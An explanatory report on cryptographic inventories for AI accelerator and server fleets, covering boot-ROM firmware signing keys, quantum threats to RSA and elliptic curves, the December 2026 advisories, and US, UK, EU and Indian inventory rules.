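# Cryptographic inventories and bills of materials for AI accelerator and server fleets

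## Keys built into chips and the purpose of an inventory

A cryptographic inventory is a maintained record of what cryptography an organisation uses, where it is, what it protects, and who can change it. Companies and governments compile these inventories mainly because a sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of public-key algorithms behind most secure communication, and they have to find where those algorithms are used before they can replace them. Most of that work concerns software, which can be updated to use a new algorithm. AI accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that train and run AI models) and the servers around them are harder to deal with because their makers build some keys into the silicon, where later updates can't change them.

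### Signatures, hashes and certificates

Public-key cryptography uses keys in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a message's digital signature, which is a number that anyone with the public key can check but nobody else should be able to produce. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that no one has altered it since. The signer signs the message's hash rather than the whole message. The hash is a fixed-length value, often 256 or 384 bits, computed by a function such as SHA-256. Changing one bit of the message gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two messages with the same SHA-256 hash.

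In RSA, the signer picks two large primes p and q, publishes their product n together with an exponent e, and keeps a private exponent d such that ed leaves remainder 1 on division by (p−1)(q−1). The signature on a hash h is s = h^d mod n, though real systems pad the hash first. To check the signature, the verifier computes s^e mod n and tests whether it equals h. Anyone who could factor n could compute d. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of a fixed point G on a curve. Computing Q from d is quick, but recovering d from Q requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, for which no efficient method on ordinary computers is publicly known.

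Names such as P-256 and P-384 refer to particular elliptic curves, and the number is the curve's size in bits. Elliptic-curve keys are far shorter than RSA keys of the same strength. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that NIST, the US standards institute, has rated P-256 about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. Signing is also much faster than with RSA, and both properties suit a small security processor on a chip.

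A signature proves little unless the checker knows who holds the public key that verifies it. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The certificate's signer usually has a certificate too, signed by another party, and the chain ends at a root key that the checker must already have. That root key, or its hash, is a trust anchor, which a device accepts without further proof and uses to check everything else. The higher a compromised key sits in the chain, the more an attacker can forge. In Garrett's example from the web, a thief who has an intermediate certificate authority's key can sign certificates for any domain, while a thief who has one site's key can impersonate only that site.

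### One chip from power-on to attestation

When a typical chip gets power, it first runs its boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixed in silicon and that nobody can replace. The rest of the firmware sits in ordinary flash memory, which anyone with enough access to the board can rewrite, so the boot ROM has to check it. The vendor has signed the firmware with a private key, and the matching public key, called the firmware verification key, is stored in the same image. The boot ROM hashes that public key and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits that the vendor set at the factory. If the hashes match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the firmware's signature, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. That first piece of firmware then checks the next.

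Fusing a hash of the public key into a chip takes less space than fusing the key itself, since the hash is 256 or 384 bits long and an RSA key can be 3,072. The hash does not keep the public key secret, because anyone can read the key from a copy of the firmware. An attacker with the right algorithm needs only the public key to start computing the private key.

The chip uses the firmware verification key to check that its firmware came from the vendor. It also needs a device identity key so that outsiders can verify the chip itself. This private key is unique to the chip, which typically derives it from a secret in its fuses and never reveals it. During manufacture, the vendor reads out the matching public key and signs a certificate for it, which links the chip to the vendor's root through a certificate chain.

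Attestation uses the device identity key. A verifier, perhaps a customer about to send confidential data, sends the chip a random number. The chip collects measurements, which are hashes of its loaded firmware and settings. It signs the measurements and the random number together, using either the identity key or a short-lived key that the identity key has certified. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the vendor's root, and compares the measurements with the vendor's reference values. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard format for this exchange.

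Suppose an attacker can compute private keys from public ones. The private key for one device identity would let them impersonate that chip. The key for the vendor's root certificate would let them create identities for nonexistent chips that pass every check. The key that matches the firmware verification key would let them sign malicious firmware that runs on every chip with that verification key's hash in its fuses, typically a whole product generation. The attacker would still have to get the firmware onto the machine, but the signature check would no longer block it.

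### What a quantum computer would break

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm attacks RSA by finding how often a sequence repeats. If a number a shares no factor with n, dividing its powers a, a², a³ and so on by n leaves remainders that repeat every r steps. If r is even, the greatest common divisor of a^(r/2) − 1 and n is usually one of the secret primes, and if not, another choice of a soon works. An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find r. A quantum computer finds r by working on a superposition of many exponents at once and making the wrong answers cancel out. A variant of the algorithm recovers d from Q = dG. Longer keys offer little protection because the computation the attack needs grows only modestly with key length.

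Estimates of how large a quantum computer this takes keep changing. *A Framework for Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an older estimate of 68 million qubits to break P-256 in 24 hours and 640 million to break RSA-3072 in the same time. Those totals are now out of date. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that under a million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in less than a week. The comparison between elliptic curves and RSA is more durable than the totals. P-256 and RSA-3072 are about equally strong against ordinary computers, but the elliptic-curve key needs roughly a tenth of the quantum hardware because it is so much shorter. Hasan and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, organisations should replace elliptic curves first. They also observe that the machine is a one-time cost, after which breaking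 each further key is relatively cheap. A vendor's firmware key would be an obvious early target because a whole generation of chips relies on it.

Hash-based signatures avoid this attack because they contain no such hidden pattern. In the simplest scheme, which Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s, the signer generates two secret random numbers for each bit of the message hash and publishes the hash of each number. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. A forger would have to work backwards from a published hash to a number that is still secret. The best general quantum method for that is Grover's search, which reduces the number of tries to its square root, so a 256-bit hash still takes about 2^128 steps. Each Lamport key can sign only once, so practical schemes combine many one-time keys into a tree of hashes and use the single value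 at the top as the public key. LMS and XMSS do this and require the signer to track which keys have been used, which a vendor with a few firmware releases a year can manage. SLH-DSA doesn't require this tracking, but its signatures are much larger.

ML-DSA, the general-purpose post-quantum signature standard, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is secure only if certain short vectors in such a grid are hard to find. The evidence that they are is a long record of failed attacks, not a proof. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the structured kind of lattice behind ML-DSA and its companion for encryption, ML-KEM. For a lattice of fixed rank, the computation required grows as n^O(log n), where n measures the size of the algebraic structure. This is far slower growth than researchers had expected. But the computation also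 grows exponentially with the rank, as Scott Aaronson explains in a passage quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, the attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already infeasible.

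The cryptographers in CIRG advise everyone to continue the switch, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to design systems that let an operator replace a scheme quickly. An operator cannot replace a scheme built into a boot ROM, which is a fair argument for putting hash-based signatures there, or two unrelated algorithms side by side, even though nobody has broken ML-DSA.

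### Why silicon differs from software

When an algorithm in software weakens, administrators can install a new library, issue new certificates and stop accepting the old ones, although the work is tedious and takes large organisations years. The code that checks signatures in a boot ROM, however, is permanent. Some chips have fuse space for several key hashes, so the vendor can revoke a stolen key and move to the next. This does not help if the algorithm fails, because the boot ROM can only apply the algorithms it shipped with. A post-quantum check in later firmware does not repair the chain either, since an attacker who can forge the first stage can leave that check out. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues more generally that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable anchor remains.

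A trust anchor of this sort is a non-upgradable root. The boot ROM or the fuses fix its algorithm, and no firmware update can change it, so changing the algorithm requires a new chip. In a press release of 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because these "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and warned of costly hardware replacement if they did not.

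An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it decades later, but a forged signature is useful only while some device still checks it. Replacing signatures is therefore arguably less urgent for web certificates, which expire in months. A chip, however, checks firmware against the same key for its whole service life, so its signatures must resist forgery until the owner retires it.

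Garrett describes a milder version of the problem in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that many servers use to hold identity keys. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. If P-256 weakens, the owner can fall back on RSA-2048, though signing will be slower. The owner can also do nothing. Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars, so if breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong key on a disk. He says he has no idea what breaking P-256 costs. His reasoning holds for an identity key, where each break yields one device, but is much weaker for a firmware verification key, where an attacker can spread the cost of a single break over every chip of the generation.

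### What an inventory records

Most fleet owners already have an asset list. It might show 4,000 servers of a certain model, with their halls and firmware versions. A cryptographic inventory adds, for example, that the accelerator in those servers checks its firmware with an elliptic-curve signature on P-384, that the fuses hold the hash of the key, that only the vendor can sign, and that no update can change the algorithm. One physical asset may need a dozen such entries, some of them for parts that the asset list does not mention. The links between entries matter as much as the entries. Hasan and colleagues build their framework on this idea, starting from the registers of data, equipment and keys that an organisation already has and tracing which algorithms each piece of data ultimately depends on.

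For *Migrating Software Systems Towards Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Näther, Herzinger and colleagues (2024) screened 2,987 articles, kept 21, and found that these did not define terms, steps or roles precisely or consistently. They still sorted the migration work into four phases (diagnosis, planning, execution and maintenance) and noted that institutions were starting with inventories and risk assessments. Their criticism applies to migration vocabulary in general, not only to the word "inventory".

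Since then, official guidance has put the inventory first. In September 2026 the G7 told organisations to begin with their cryptographic dependencies, according to eSecurity Planet's *G7 Urges Organizations to Start Post-Quantum Migration Now* (2026). An inventory is also the first of six steps in the NSA's December advisory, as R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes. In its press release, the NSA makes the scope more concrete by asking for public-key algorithms, digital signatures and "firmware validation mechanisms", which brings the boot ROM and the fuses into the inventory. There is not yet a shared definition of an inventory, however, so two organisations could both comply with records that no one could compare.

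### The announcements of December 2026

The practical purpose of an inventory is to identify quickly which devices use an algorithm that has weakened. A real case arose in the first week of December 2026, but nobody would say which algorithm had weakened.

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing AI companies' disclosure of discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). NIST issued a statement on 3 December that also named no algorithms (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). On 5 December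 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but they too named no algorithms, and they withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November lattice papers, and that both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

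Outsiders had to look for hints in the NSA's advisory, which tells operators to search in particular for several kinds of algorithm, including EdDSA and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. The list omits RSA, and elsewhere the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys and 2,048-bit RSA for some legacy systems. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum algorithm would pose no such threat without a machine to run it. Garrett leans the same way, noting that Chrome is about to stop trusting P-256 keys in intermediate certificates but will continue to trust RSA-2048 there. He also offers an innocent explanation, that the NSA may simply not want to encourage anything weaker than necessary and may see no legacy reason to make an exception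 for P-256. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, gave a broader warning. In a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he said he had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. He may know more than the others, or he may simply want everyone to hurry. The case against 256-bit curves is better supported than his broader claim because it explains both the NSA's list and Chrome's behaviour, but it is still an inference.

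A fleet owner with a good inventory does not need to settle the dispute. The owner can search for P-256, then for all elliptic curves, then for RSA, and see how many machines each reading would affect and how many of those have roots that no update can change. The episode also shows that inventory entries must name the specific curve. The label "quantum-vulnerable" covers RSA and every elliptic curve, so it would not have narrowed the search. "Elliptic-curve signature" would have grouped P-384, which the NSA still accepts, with P-256, which it does not.

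### Who needs the answer

Owners want to know what to patch, isolate or replace and, when they buy new chips, which ones will still be in use after their built-in cryptography is no longer secure. Customers who rent accelerators in someone else's data centre cannot inspect the machines, so they rely on attestation and its underlying algorithms, often without being told which algorithms those are. Auditors need answers they can check against evidence, because an owner who calls the fleet "quantum-ready" may mean only the network connections.

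Governments also have an interest, because some proposals for controlling exports of advanced chips or verifying agreements about AI would have accelerators report their location or firmware in signed statements that another state could check. The adversary may then be the chip's owner, with unlimited physical access and a national budget. If it could derive the vendor's private root key, it could produce valid attestations for chips that had been moved elsewhere, and the inspecting government would see nothing wrong.

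## What governments require to be inventoried

The United States has the most detailed inventory rules, but they bind federal agencies, not the companies that own most AI accelerators. Other governments mostly issue advice rather than requirements. One way to compare the rules is to ask whether a server's owner would have to list the key that the GPU's boot ROM relies on. In this example, the GPU checks its firmware with ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature algorithm, on the curve P-384.

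### The first federal inventory

In National Security Memorandum 10, issued in May 2022, President Biden set the goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible by 2035. He told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, to write the inventory rules. OMB's director issued them that November in *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (M-23-02) (Young, 2022). Agencies had to submit a first inventory by 4 May 2023 and must submit a new one every year until 2035, unless later guidance replaces this requirement. The inventories go to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

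The inventory requirement covers "high impact" systems, where a breach would do the most serious damage on the government's rating scale, and "high value assets", which agencies designate separately. It also covers any other system that the agency thinks a quantum computer would particularly threaten. Machines that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf count, so a rented GPU cluster may be covered. National security systems are excluded. Agencies may also leave out all other systems for now, and any cryptography not in active use.

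For each system in scope, an agency must report:

- the system's identifier and security rating, and its high-value-asset number if it has one
- for every quantum-vulnerable cryptographic system in it, the algorithm, the service it provides, and the length of the keys or modules
- whether that cryptography comes in a commercial, government or custom software package, and from whom
- the operating system and its version, where there is one
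- who hosts the system, including the name of any cloud provider
- what kinds of data it holds and how long they need protection
- any notes the agency thinks relevant

A GPU's boot ROM belongs on this list if it meets OMB's definition of a cryptographic system. Young's memorandum defines one as "an active software or hardware implementation" of algorithms that exchange encryption keys, encrypt connections, or provide "creation and validation of digital signatures". The boot ROM fits this definition well. It is part of the hardware, it validates a signature every time the chip starts, and ECDSA is on the memorandum's list of vulnerable algorithms. OMB can't have intended "creation and validation" to exclude hardware that only validates signatures, as an agency might argue, because that would also exempt every computer that only checks signed updates. The exclusion of inactive cryptography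 doesn't exempt the boot ROM either, because OMB counts anything that could run during operation, even if only old clients trigger it.

So an agency with this GPU in a high impact system should list the key, but the entry would give only the algorithm (ECDSA), its use (signature validation) and the key length (384 bits). The form has no field for where the key is stored, whether an update could change it or who holds the matching private key. These facts distinguish a non-upgradable root from a library that an administrator can patch. An agency could put them in the notes, but it doesn't have to. The form also doesn't require the name of the curve, so a 256-bit entry might mean P-256 or one of several other curves of that length.

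Young also promised a process for identifying cryptographic systems that many agencies share, so that the agencies would not each have to list them. GPU boot ROMs would suit this process because every chip of a generation typically has the same one. A single central entry could then serve the whole government. The inventories are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has written such an entry.

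Congress put the duty into law in December 2022 with the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which a president cannot revoke by order. The Act also exempts national security systems. It requires agencies to maintain an inventory of information technology that is vulnerable to decryption by quantum computers, which is narrower than OMB's wording. On a strict reading, this excludes firmware verification keys, because they protect no secret data and an attacker who forges a signature has not decrypted anything. OMB's memorandum therefore sets the clearer duty to inventory keys in chips, but a later administration can rewrite it.

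### What agencies managed to list

*Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the inventories, funding assessments and planning documents of 24 large agencies with three practices drawn from OMB's guidance. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) lists the practices as keeping an annually updated inventory of systems with vulnerable cryptography, identifying the money needed to migrate them, and testing post-quantum algorithms within the agency. None of the agencies had fully addressed all three practices, and only one had fully addressed any of them.

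Most of the inventories did not identify all of the agency's high impact systems or high value assets, according to FedScoop, and some lacked required data such as the operating system or covered only some of the vulnerable algorithms. The auditors blamed a lack of cryptographic expertise, automated tools and processes for maintaining an inventory. Officials at one department, which GAO did not name, said their unclassified systems support more than four million physical and virtual devices. An agency that can't report a priority system's operating system has probably not recorded the boot ROM of a GPU inside it, although GAO's public findings do not cover that level of detail.

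GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two agreed in part, seven took no position, and one disagreed with three of the four recommendations it received. The Department of the Interior did not reply. ONCD officials defended the results by saying that they had always meant the inventory to become more detailed each year. That is a reasonable explanation for entries that lack detail, but it does not explain why some systems were missing from the inventory.

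GAO published the report on 6 October 2026, but it is the public version of a sensitive report from September 2025, and the auditing ran from February 2024 to September 2025. It therefore covers how agencies carried out the 2022 memorandum, but not what they have done since the rules changed in June 2026.

### The order and memorandum of June 2026

Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, requires agencies to move their high value assets and high impact systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Key establishment is the step in which two computers agree on a secret encryption key. The GPU's firmware check verifies a signature, so the 2031 deadline applies to it.

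Two days later, OMB issued memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). It requires agencies to migrate their systems in order of priority and to aim to remove as much of the quantum risk as they can by the end of 2030, whereas the 2022 goal was 2035. It also gives each agency 120 days, until 22 October, to submit a migration plan, and describes five phases that the plan should follow.

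| Phase | Years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026–2027 | Inventory, risk assessment, strategy and governance |
| 2 | 2027–2028 | Pilots and the first migrations of priority systems |
| 3 | 2028–2030 | Post-quantum key establishment in priority systems |
| 4 | 2031 | Post-quantum signatures in priority systems |
| 5 | 2035 | All remaining systems, depending on risk and on what vendors offer |

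The memorandum also fulfilled OMB's duty under the 2022 Act, which gave it a year from the publication of NIST's post-quantum standards to tell agencies how to set priorities and plan. NIST published the standards in August 2024, so the guidance came about ten months late. The drafting shows some haste. The plans must contain milestones for "all three migration phases", although there are five, and a footnote on digital signatures refers readers to the standard that contains ECDSA and RSA rather than to either of the post-quantum signature standards.

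Much of the memorandum is advice. It requires agencies to submit a plan explaining the methods and automated tools behind their cryptographic inventory, but only recommends what form the inventory should take. Vought says agencies should build it with automated tools wherever possible and feed the results into a central cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) covering the whole agency. The tools he lists analyse software bills of materials, search code for cryptographic functions, and scan networks for protocols. None of them would normally find a signature check in a GPU's boot ROM, because that code is neither in the agency's software nor visible in its network traffic. An agency could therefore follow all of OMB's advice on tools and still have no boot ROMs in its CBOM. In a joint factsheet in August 2023, CISA, the NSA and NIST had warned that discovery tools may miss cryptography embedded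 inside products, and told organisations to ask their vendors about it.

The memorandum does not mention M-23-02 or expressly cancel its annual inventory, so the older definition, which includes "hardware implementation" and "validation", presumably still applies. Vought's list of vulnerable algorithms again includes ECDSA. He encourages agencies to treat any unlisted public-key algorithm as vulnerable unless they know for certain that it is resistant. The same caution would be sensible for a chip whose vendor won't say which algorithms its boot ROM uses, though OMB doesn't address that case.

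Two of the binding sentences affect hardware more directly than the inventory does. The first, from OMB, requires agencies to identify systems "incapable of supporting PQC or hybrid cryptography" and prioritize them for replacement or decommissioning. (Hybrid cryptography combines an old and a new algorithm so that an attacker has to break both.) How this applies to the GPU server depends on what it means for a system to support post-quantum cryptography. The agency could argue that the server does, because its operating system can already set up ML-KEM connections. But if every signature check counts, the server is incapable for as long as its GPU can verify only ECDSA. OMB doesn't say which reading is correct. The stricter one fits the executive order better, because the order sets a separate deadline for signatures, and a server with even one permanent ECDSA check cannot fully meet it.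 An agency that adopts the stricter reading has to know about the boot ROM to comply, even if no form has a field for it.

In the second sentence, Vought writes that device attestation, which often relies on a TPM, "must be migrated to PQC algorithms" so that no one can impersonate a device. Because of the word "often", the sentence can also cover attestation rooted elsewhere, including in a GPU's own device identity key. Most older TPMs support only RSA-2048 and P-256, so many servers will need new hardware. The sentence covers device identity keys but not the firmware verification key, even though an attacker who can forge firmware can often make the attestation worthless too. It appears in an appendix headed "Technical Implementation Guidance" and has no date of its own, so an agency would probably read it together with the 2031 phase for signatures.

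### Rented machines and private owners

An agency that rents accelerators in a commercial cloud has a weaker duty under M-26-15 than under the older M-23-02. M-23-02 covers systems that others operate on the agency's behalf, whereas the migration duty in M-26-15 is limited to systems that agencies "own or operate". For cloud services, M-26-15 says only that agencies should agree with their providers on who migrates what. CISA and the Department of War will lead the work for providers authorised under FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. A GPU's firmware check would naturally be the provider's responsibility, and the provider in turn depends on the chip vendor.

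Purchasing rules could affect vendors sooner. In January 2026 CISA published a list of product categories in which post-quantum products are already widely available, and others that are still moving toward that point. Cloud infrastructure, web browsers and web servers are in the first group, and computers, which include accelerator servers, are in the second. Vought says that agencies should refer to this list and include post-quantum requirements when they buy products in those categories. Most of the available products use the new algorithms for key establishment, but support for signatures lags behind. A buyer who asks only whether a server "supports PQC" may therefore get a truthful yes that applies to its network connections but not to its boot ROM.

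None of this binds a company that trains models on its own machines. The federal dates are not universal obligations, as The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026) points out, but they will still affect suppliers of large public customers. Coker reports that some fleet owners have also set their own dates, with Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aiming for full migration by 2029. If "full" includes the chips, Google and Microsoft would by then have to retire or exempt any accelerator whose boot ROM checks only an elliptic-curve or RSA signature.

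### When NIST withdraws the old algorithms

Vought requires agencies to align their plans with NIST Internal Report 8547, which sets out when NIST's standards will stop allowing quantum-vulnerable algorithms. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published the final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, on 27 October, five days after the agencies' plans were due. Agencies that met their deadline therefore had to work from the draft that NIST (2024) had released for comment.

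The final version of NIST IR 8547 deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. This change from the draft matters for chips. The draft set dates by security strength, as the table in AppViewX's *A Closer Look at NIST’s Deadlines to Deprecate Legacy Encryption Algorithms* shows. It deprecated ECDSA at 112 bits of strength after 2030 and disallowed it after 2035, but gave ECDSA at 128 bits or more only the 2035 date. P-256 has a strength of about 128 bits and P-384 about 192, so neither had a 2030 date. The final version keeps the ban after 2035, according to both Maldonado (2026), in *NIST fija el calendario para jubilar la criptografía clásica*, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

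Under NIST's general timetable, a deprecated algorithm is still allowed, "but at the user's own risk", as Dustin Moody, one of its authors, told reporters, whereas a disallowed algorithm can no longer be used. The timetable would therefore let an agency keep the GPU with its P-384 check between 2031 and 2035 if it accepts the risk. The executive order is stricter for high-impact systems and requires post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

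The rules may also treat making a signature differently from checking one. *The NIST's new plan for digital signatures*, from the embedded Linux company Bootlin, examines an earlier NIST plan to retire weaker RSA signatures after 2030. That plan restricted making new signatures but let devices keep verifying old ones as "legacy use". A boot ROM limited to RSA-2048 could continue to start its existing firmware, but its vendor could not sign a new update after the cut-off and remain compliant. If NIST applies the same distinction to elliptic curves, the GPU in the example could lawfully run its last approved firmware after 2035 but not receive another security fix. The agency would probably have to replace it well before the ban on verification mattered.

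Moody and colleagues do not create an inventory, but they give cryptographic hardware and code signing separate sections. Coker reports that they also urge agencies to look beyond their own components to the entire cryptographic supply chain. Their report is useful for an inventory because it assigns an end date to every algorithm, but an agency can apply those dates only to algorithms it has recorded.

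### National security systems

The Act and both OMB memoranda exclude national security systems, for which the NSA sets the cryptographic rules. Agencies that run these systems were required to take inventory even earlier. In National Security Memorandum 8, issued in January 2022, President Biden gave them 180 days to identify encryption that did not comply with the NSA's approved algorithms and report it with a timeline for replacing it. Agencies did not have to list compliant algorithms, which at the time included ECDSA on P-384, so the GPU in the example would not have needed an entry.

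The NSA changed its list of approved algorithms in September 2022 with the second version of its Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite, CNSA 2.0. For signing software and firmware, the NSA approves the hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS, and also accepts ML-DSA at its largest parameter size. Firmware signing has the earliest dates in the suite. Vendors were to support and prefer the new algorithms by 2025 and are to use them exclusively by 2030. *Quantum-Resistant Code Signing Secured by Hardware Security Modules*, a sponsored page on GovExec, gives three reasons for starting with hash-based signatures: code signing is urgent, standards already exist, and the schemes have proven resilient. Long chip lifetimes are a further reason, because a chip's boot ROM has to contain the new algorithm when the chip is manufactured, years before the deadline for using it.

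From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 unless the NSA notes an exception. Agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support it by the end of 2030, and the new algorithms become mandatory throughout these systems by the end of 2031. After setting these dates, the NSA told system owners to move faster in an advisory of 2 December 2026.

CNSA 2.0 specifies which algorithms owners should use and by when, but it doesn't require a list of keys. An owner still can't show that a GPU complies without knowing what its boot ROM checks. The December advisory comes closer to explicitly requiring an inventory for chips, because the "firmware validation mechanisms" that the NSA wants listed include the boot ROM's check. The advisory describes the key used in that check more directly than any other American text discussed here, but it is addressed to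 the owners of the smallest and most secretive group of systems.

### India, Britain and the European Union

India's guidance covers format in the most detail. CERT-In, the national agency for computer security incidents, first issued guidelines for software bills of materials and in July 2025 extended them to cryptography, quantum technology, AI and hardware. They are meant for government bodies, the public sector, essential services, and companies that export software or provide software services. CERT-In recommends both a CBOM and a hardware bill of materials (HBOM), which lists physical components. A vendor that produced both would name the GPU in the HBOM and its algorithms and keys in the CBOM. But a vendor could leave the boot ROM key out of both lists, assuming each time that it belonged in the other, because the key is cryptography that comes with a component rather than with a software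 package. The guidelines are also only recommendations, so no one would have to list the key unless a regulator or a buyer wrote them into a rule or a contract.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concentrates on timing. In March 2025 it told large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure to complete a full discovery exercise and an initial migration plan by 2028, their highest-priority migrations by 2031, and all migration by 2035. Coker counts the UK among governments with milestones between 2028 and 2030 for making critical systems quantum-safe, but the NCSC's 2028 deadline is for discovery and initial planning. The discovery exercise covers the whole estate, so a thorough organisation would include its GPUs. The NCSC prescribes no set of fields comparable to OMB's, so two British owners could finish the exercise with very different lists.

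In the EU, the member states' cybersecurity authorities published a roadmap for the transition to post-quantum cryptography in June 2025. They want every member state to take a set of first steps by the end of 2026, including helping organisations manage their cryptographic assets and map what depends on them. High-risk uses should complete the transition by the end of 2030 and medium-risk uses by the end of 2035. The roadmap is not binding, and each state decides what its organisations must record. The Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and will require makers of digital products to draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the top-level components. This could include a GPU's firmware packages, but the requirement alone would not cover the key that checks them, because a key hash in fuses is not a software component.

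The roadmap has one target that bears directly on boot ROMs. The authorities want quantum-safe upgrades of software and firmware enabled by default by the end of 2030. A vendor can meet this target for a GPU by adding a post-quantum signature to each update and having the firmware already running on the chip verify that signature, without changing the boot ROM's own ECDSA check.

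## Listing the cryptographic functions of an accelerator server

A GPU that checks an ECDSA signature in its boot ROM and a post-quantum signature in later firmware needs two inventory entries, because an update can change the firmware check but not the ROM check. Other server components also need a separate entry for each cryptographic function. Before recording anything, the owner has to work out which devices hold keys, and then what each device uses them for.

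### Which devices hold keys

The Open Compute Project is an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. Its announcement *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* starts from the principle that every device must have its own root of trust, which verifies the device's firmware at boot, keeps it authentic through updates and restores it after corruption.

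An accelerator server contains dozens of such devices. NVIDIA's DGX H100 has eight GPUs, four NVSwitch chips that carry traffic between them, two Intel CPUs, and eight network cards that connect the server to the rest of the cluster. It has two more network cards for storage and management traffic, eight self-encrypting drives, two boot drives, and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer through which administrators control the server remotely. NVIDIA's component table omits the TPM, but the service manual for the same server has a chapter on replacing it, so an owner who works from a single specification sheet will miss parts like this.

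Some servers also use data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and operating system. NVIDIA lists two roots of trust on its BlueField DPU. An internal one holds the measurements for the card's Arm processors and network hardware, and an external one covers the card's own BMC. The inventory has to cover both roots, even though the card is a single entry on an asset list.

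An external root of trust is a separate chip on the board that measures, and in some designs verifies, the firmware of a neighbouring device. The switch tray in NVIDIA's GB200 rack system has a TPM and five external roots of trust: two for the NVSwitches and one each for the BMC, the CPU's boot firmware and a programmable logic chip. NVIDIA expects each external root to report measurements for both itself and the component it protects. The five chips, which few asset lists mention, therefore account for ten sets of firmware.

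The list of devices will probably grow. Caliptra is an open root-of-trust design, with contributors from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, that chipmakers can build into their own products. The specification first targeted CPUs, GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives, and version 2.0 adds BMCs, hard disks, memory modules and power supplies (CHIPS Alliance, 2024). A DGX H100 has 32 memory modules and six power supplies, which could all be added to the list.

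### What each device uses its keys for

An entry such as "GPU: uses P-384" could refer to any of several keys. They do different work, and different people can change them.

| Function | What the cryptography does | What usually determines the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Checks that firmware is genuine before it runs | Boot ROM and fuses, or earlier firmware |
| Device identity | Signs the device's measurements | The device's ROM or firmware |
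| Certificate issuance | Vouches for the device's identity key | The vendor's or owner's certificate authority |
| Session key exchange | Lets two devices agree on a key for an encrypted link | Firmware and drivers at both ends |
| Signed reference measurements | Shows that the vendor's list of expected hashes is genuine | The vendor's signing service and the verifier's software |
| Storage encryption | Makes a stolen drive unreadable | The drive's hardware and firmware |

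Firmware verification can involve more than one key. Caliptra's ROM checks the vendor's signature and, if the machine's owner has installed a key, the owner's signature too. The factory burns the hash of the vendor's keys into fuses, while CHIPS Alliance expects the owner's hash to be fused later, in the field. The inventory needs to list both the vendor's and the owner's keys because a fleet owner can choose only the owner's.

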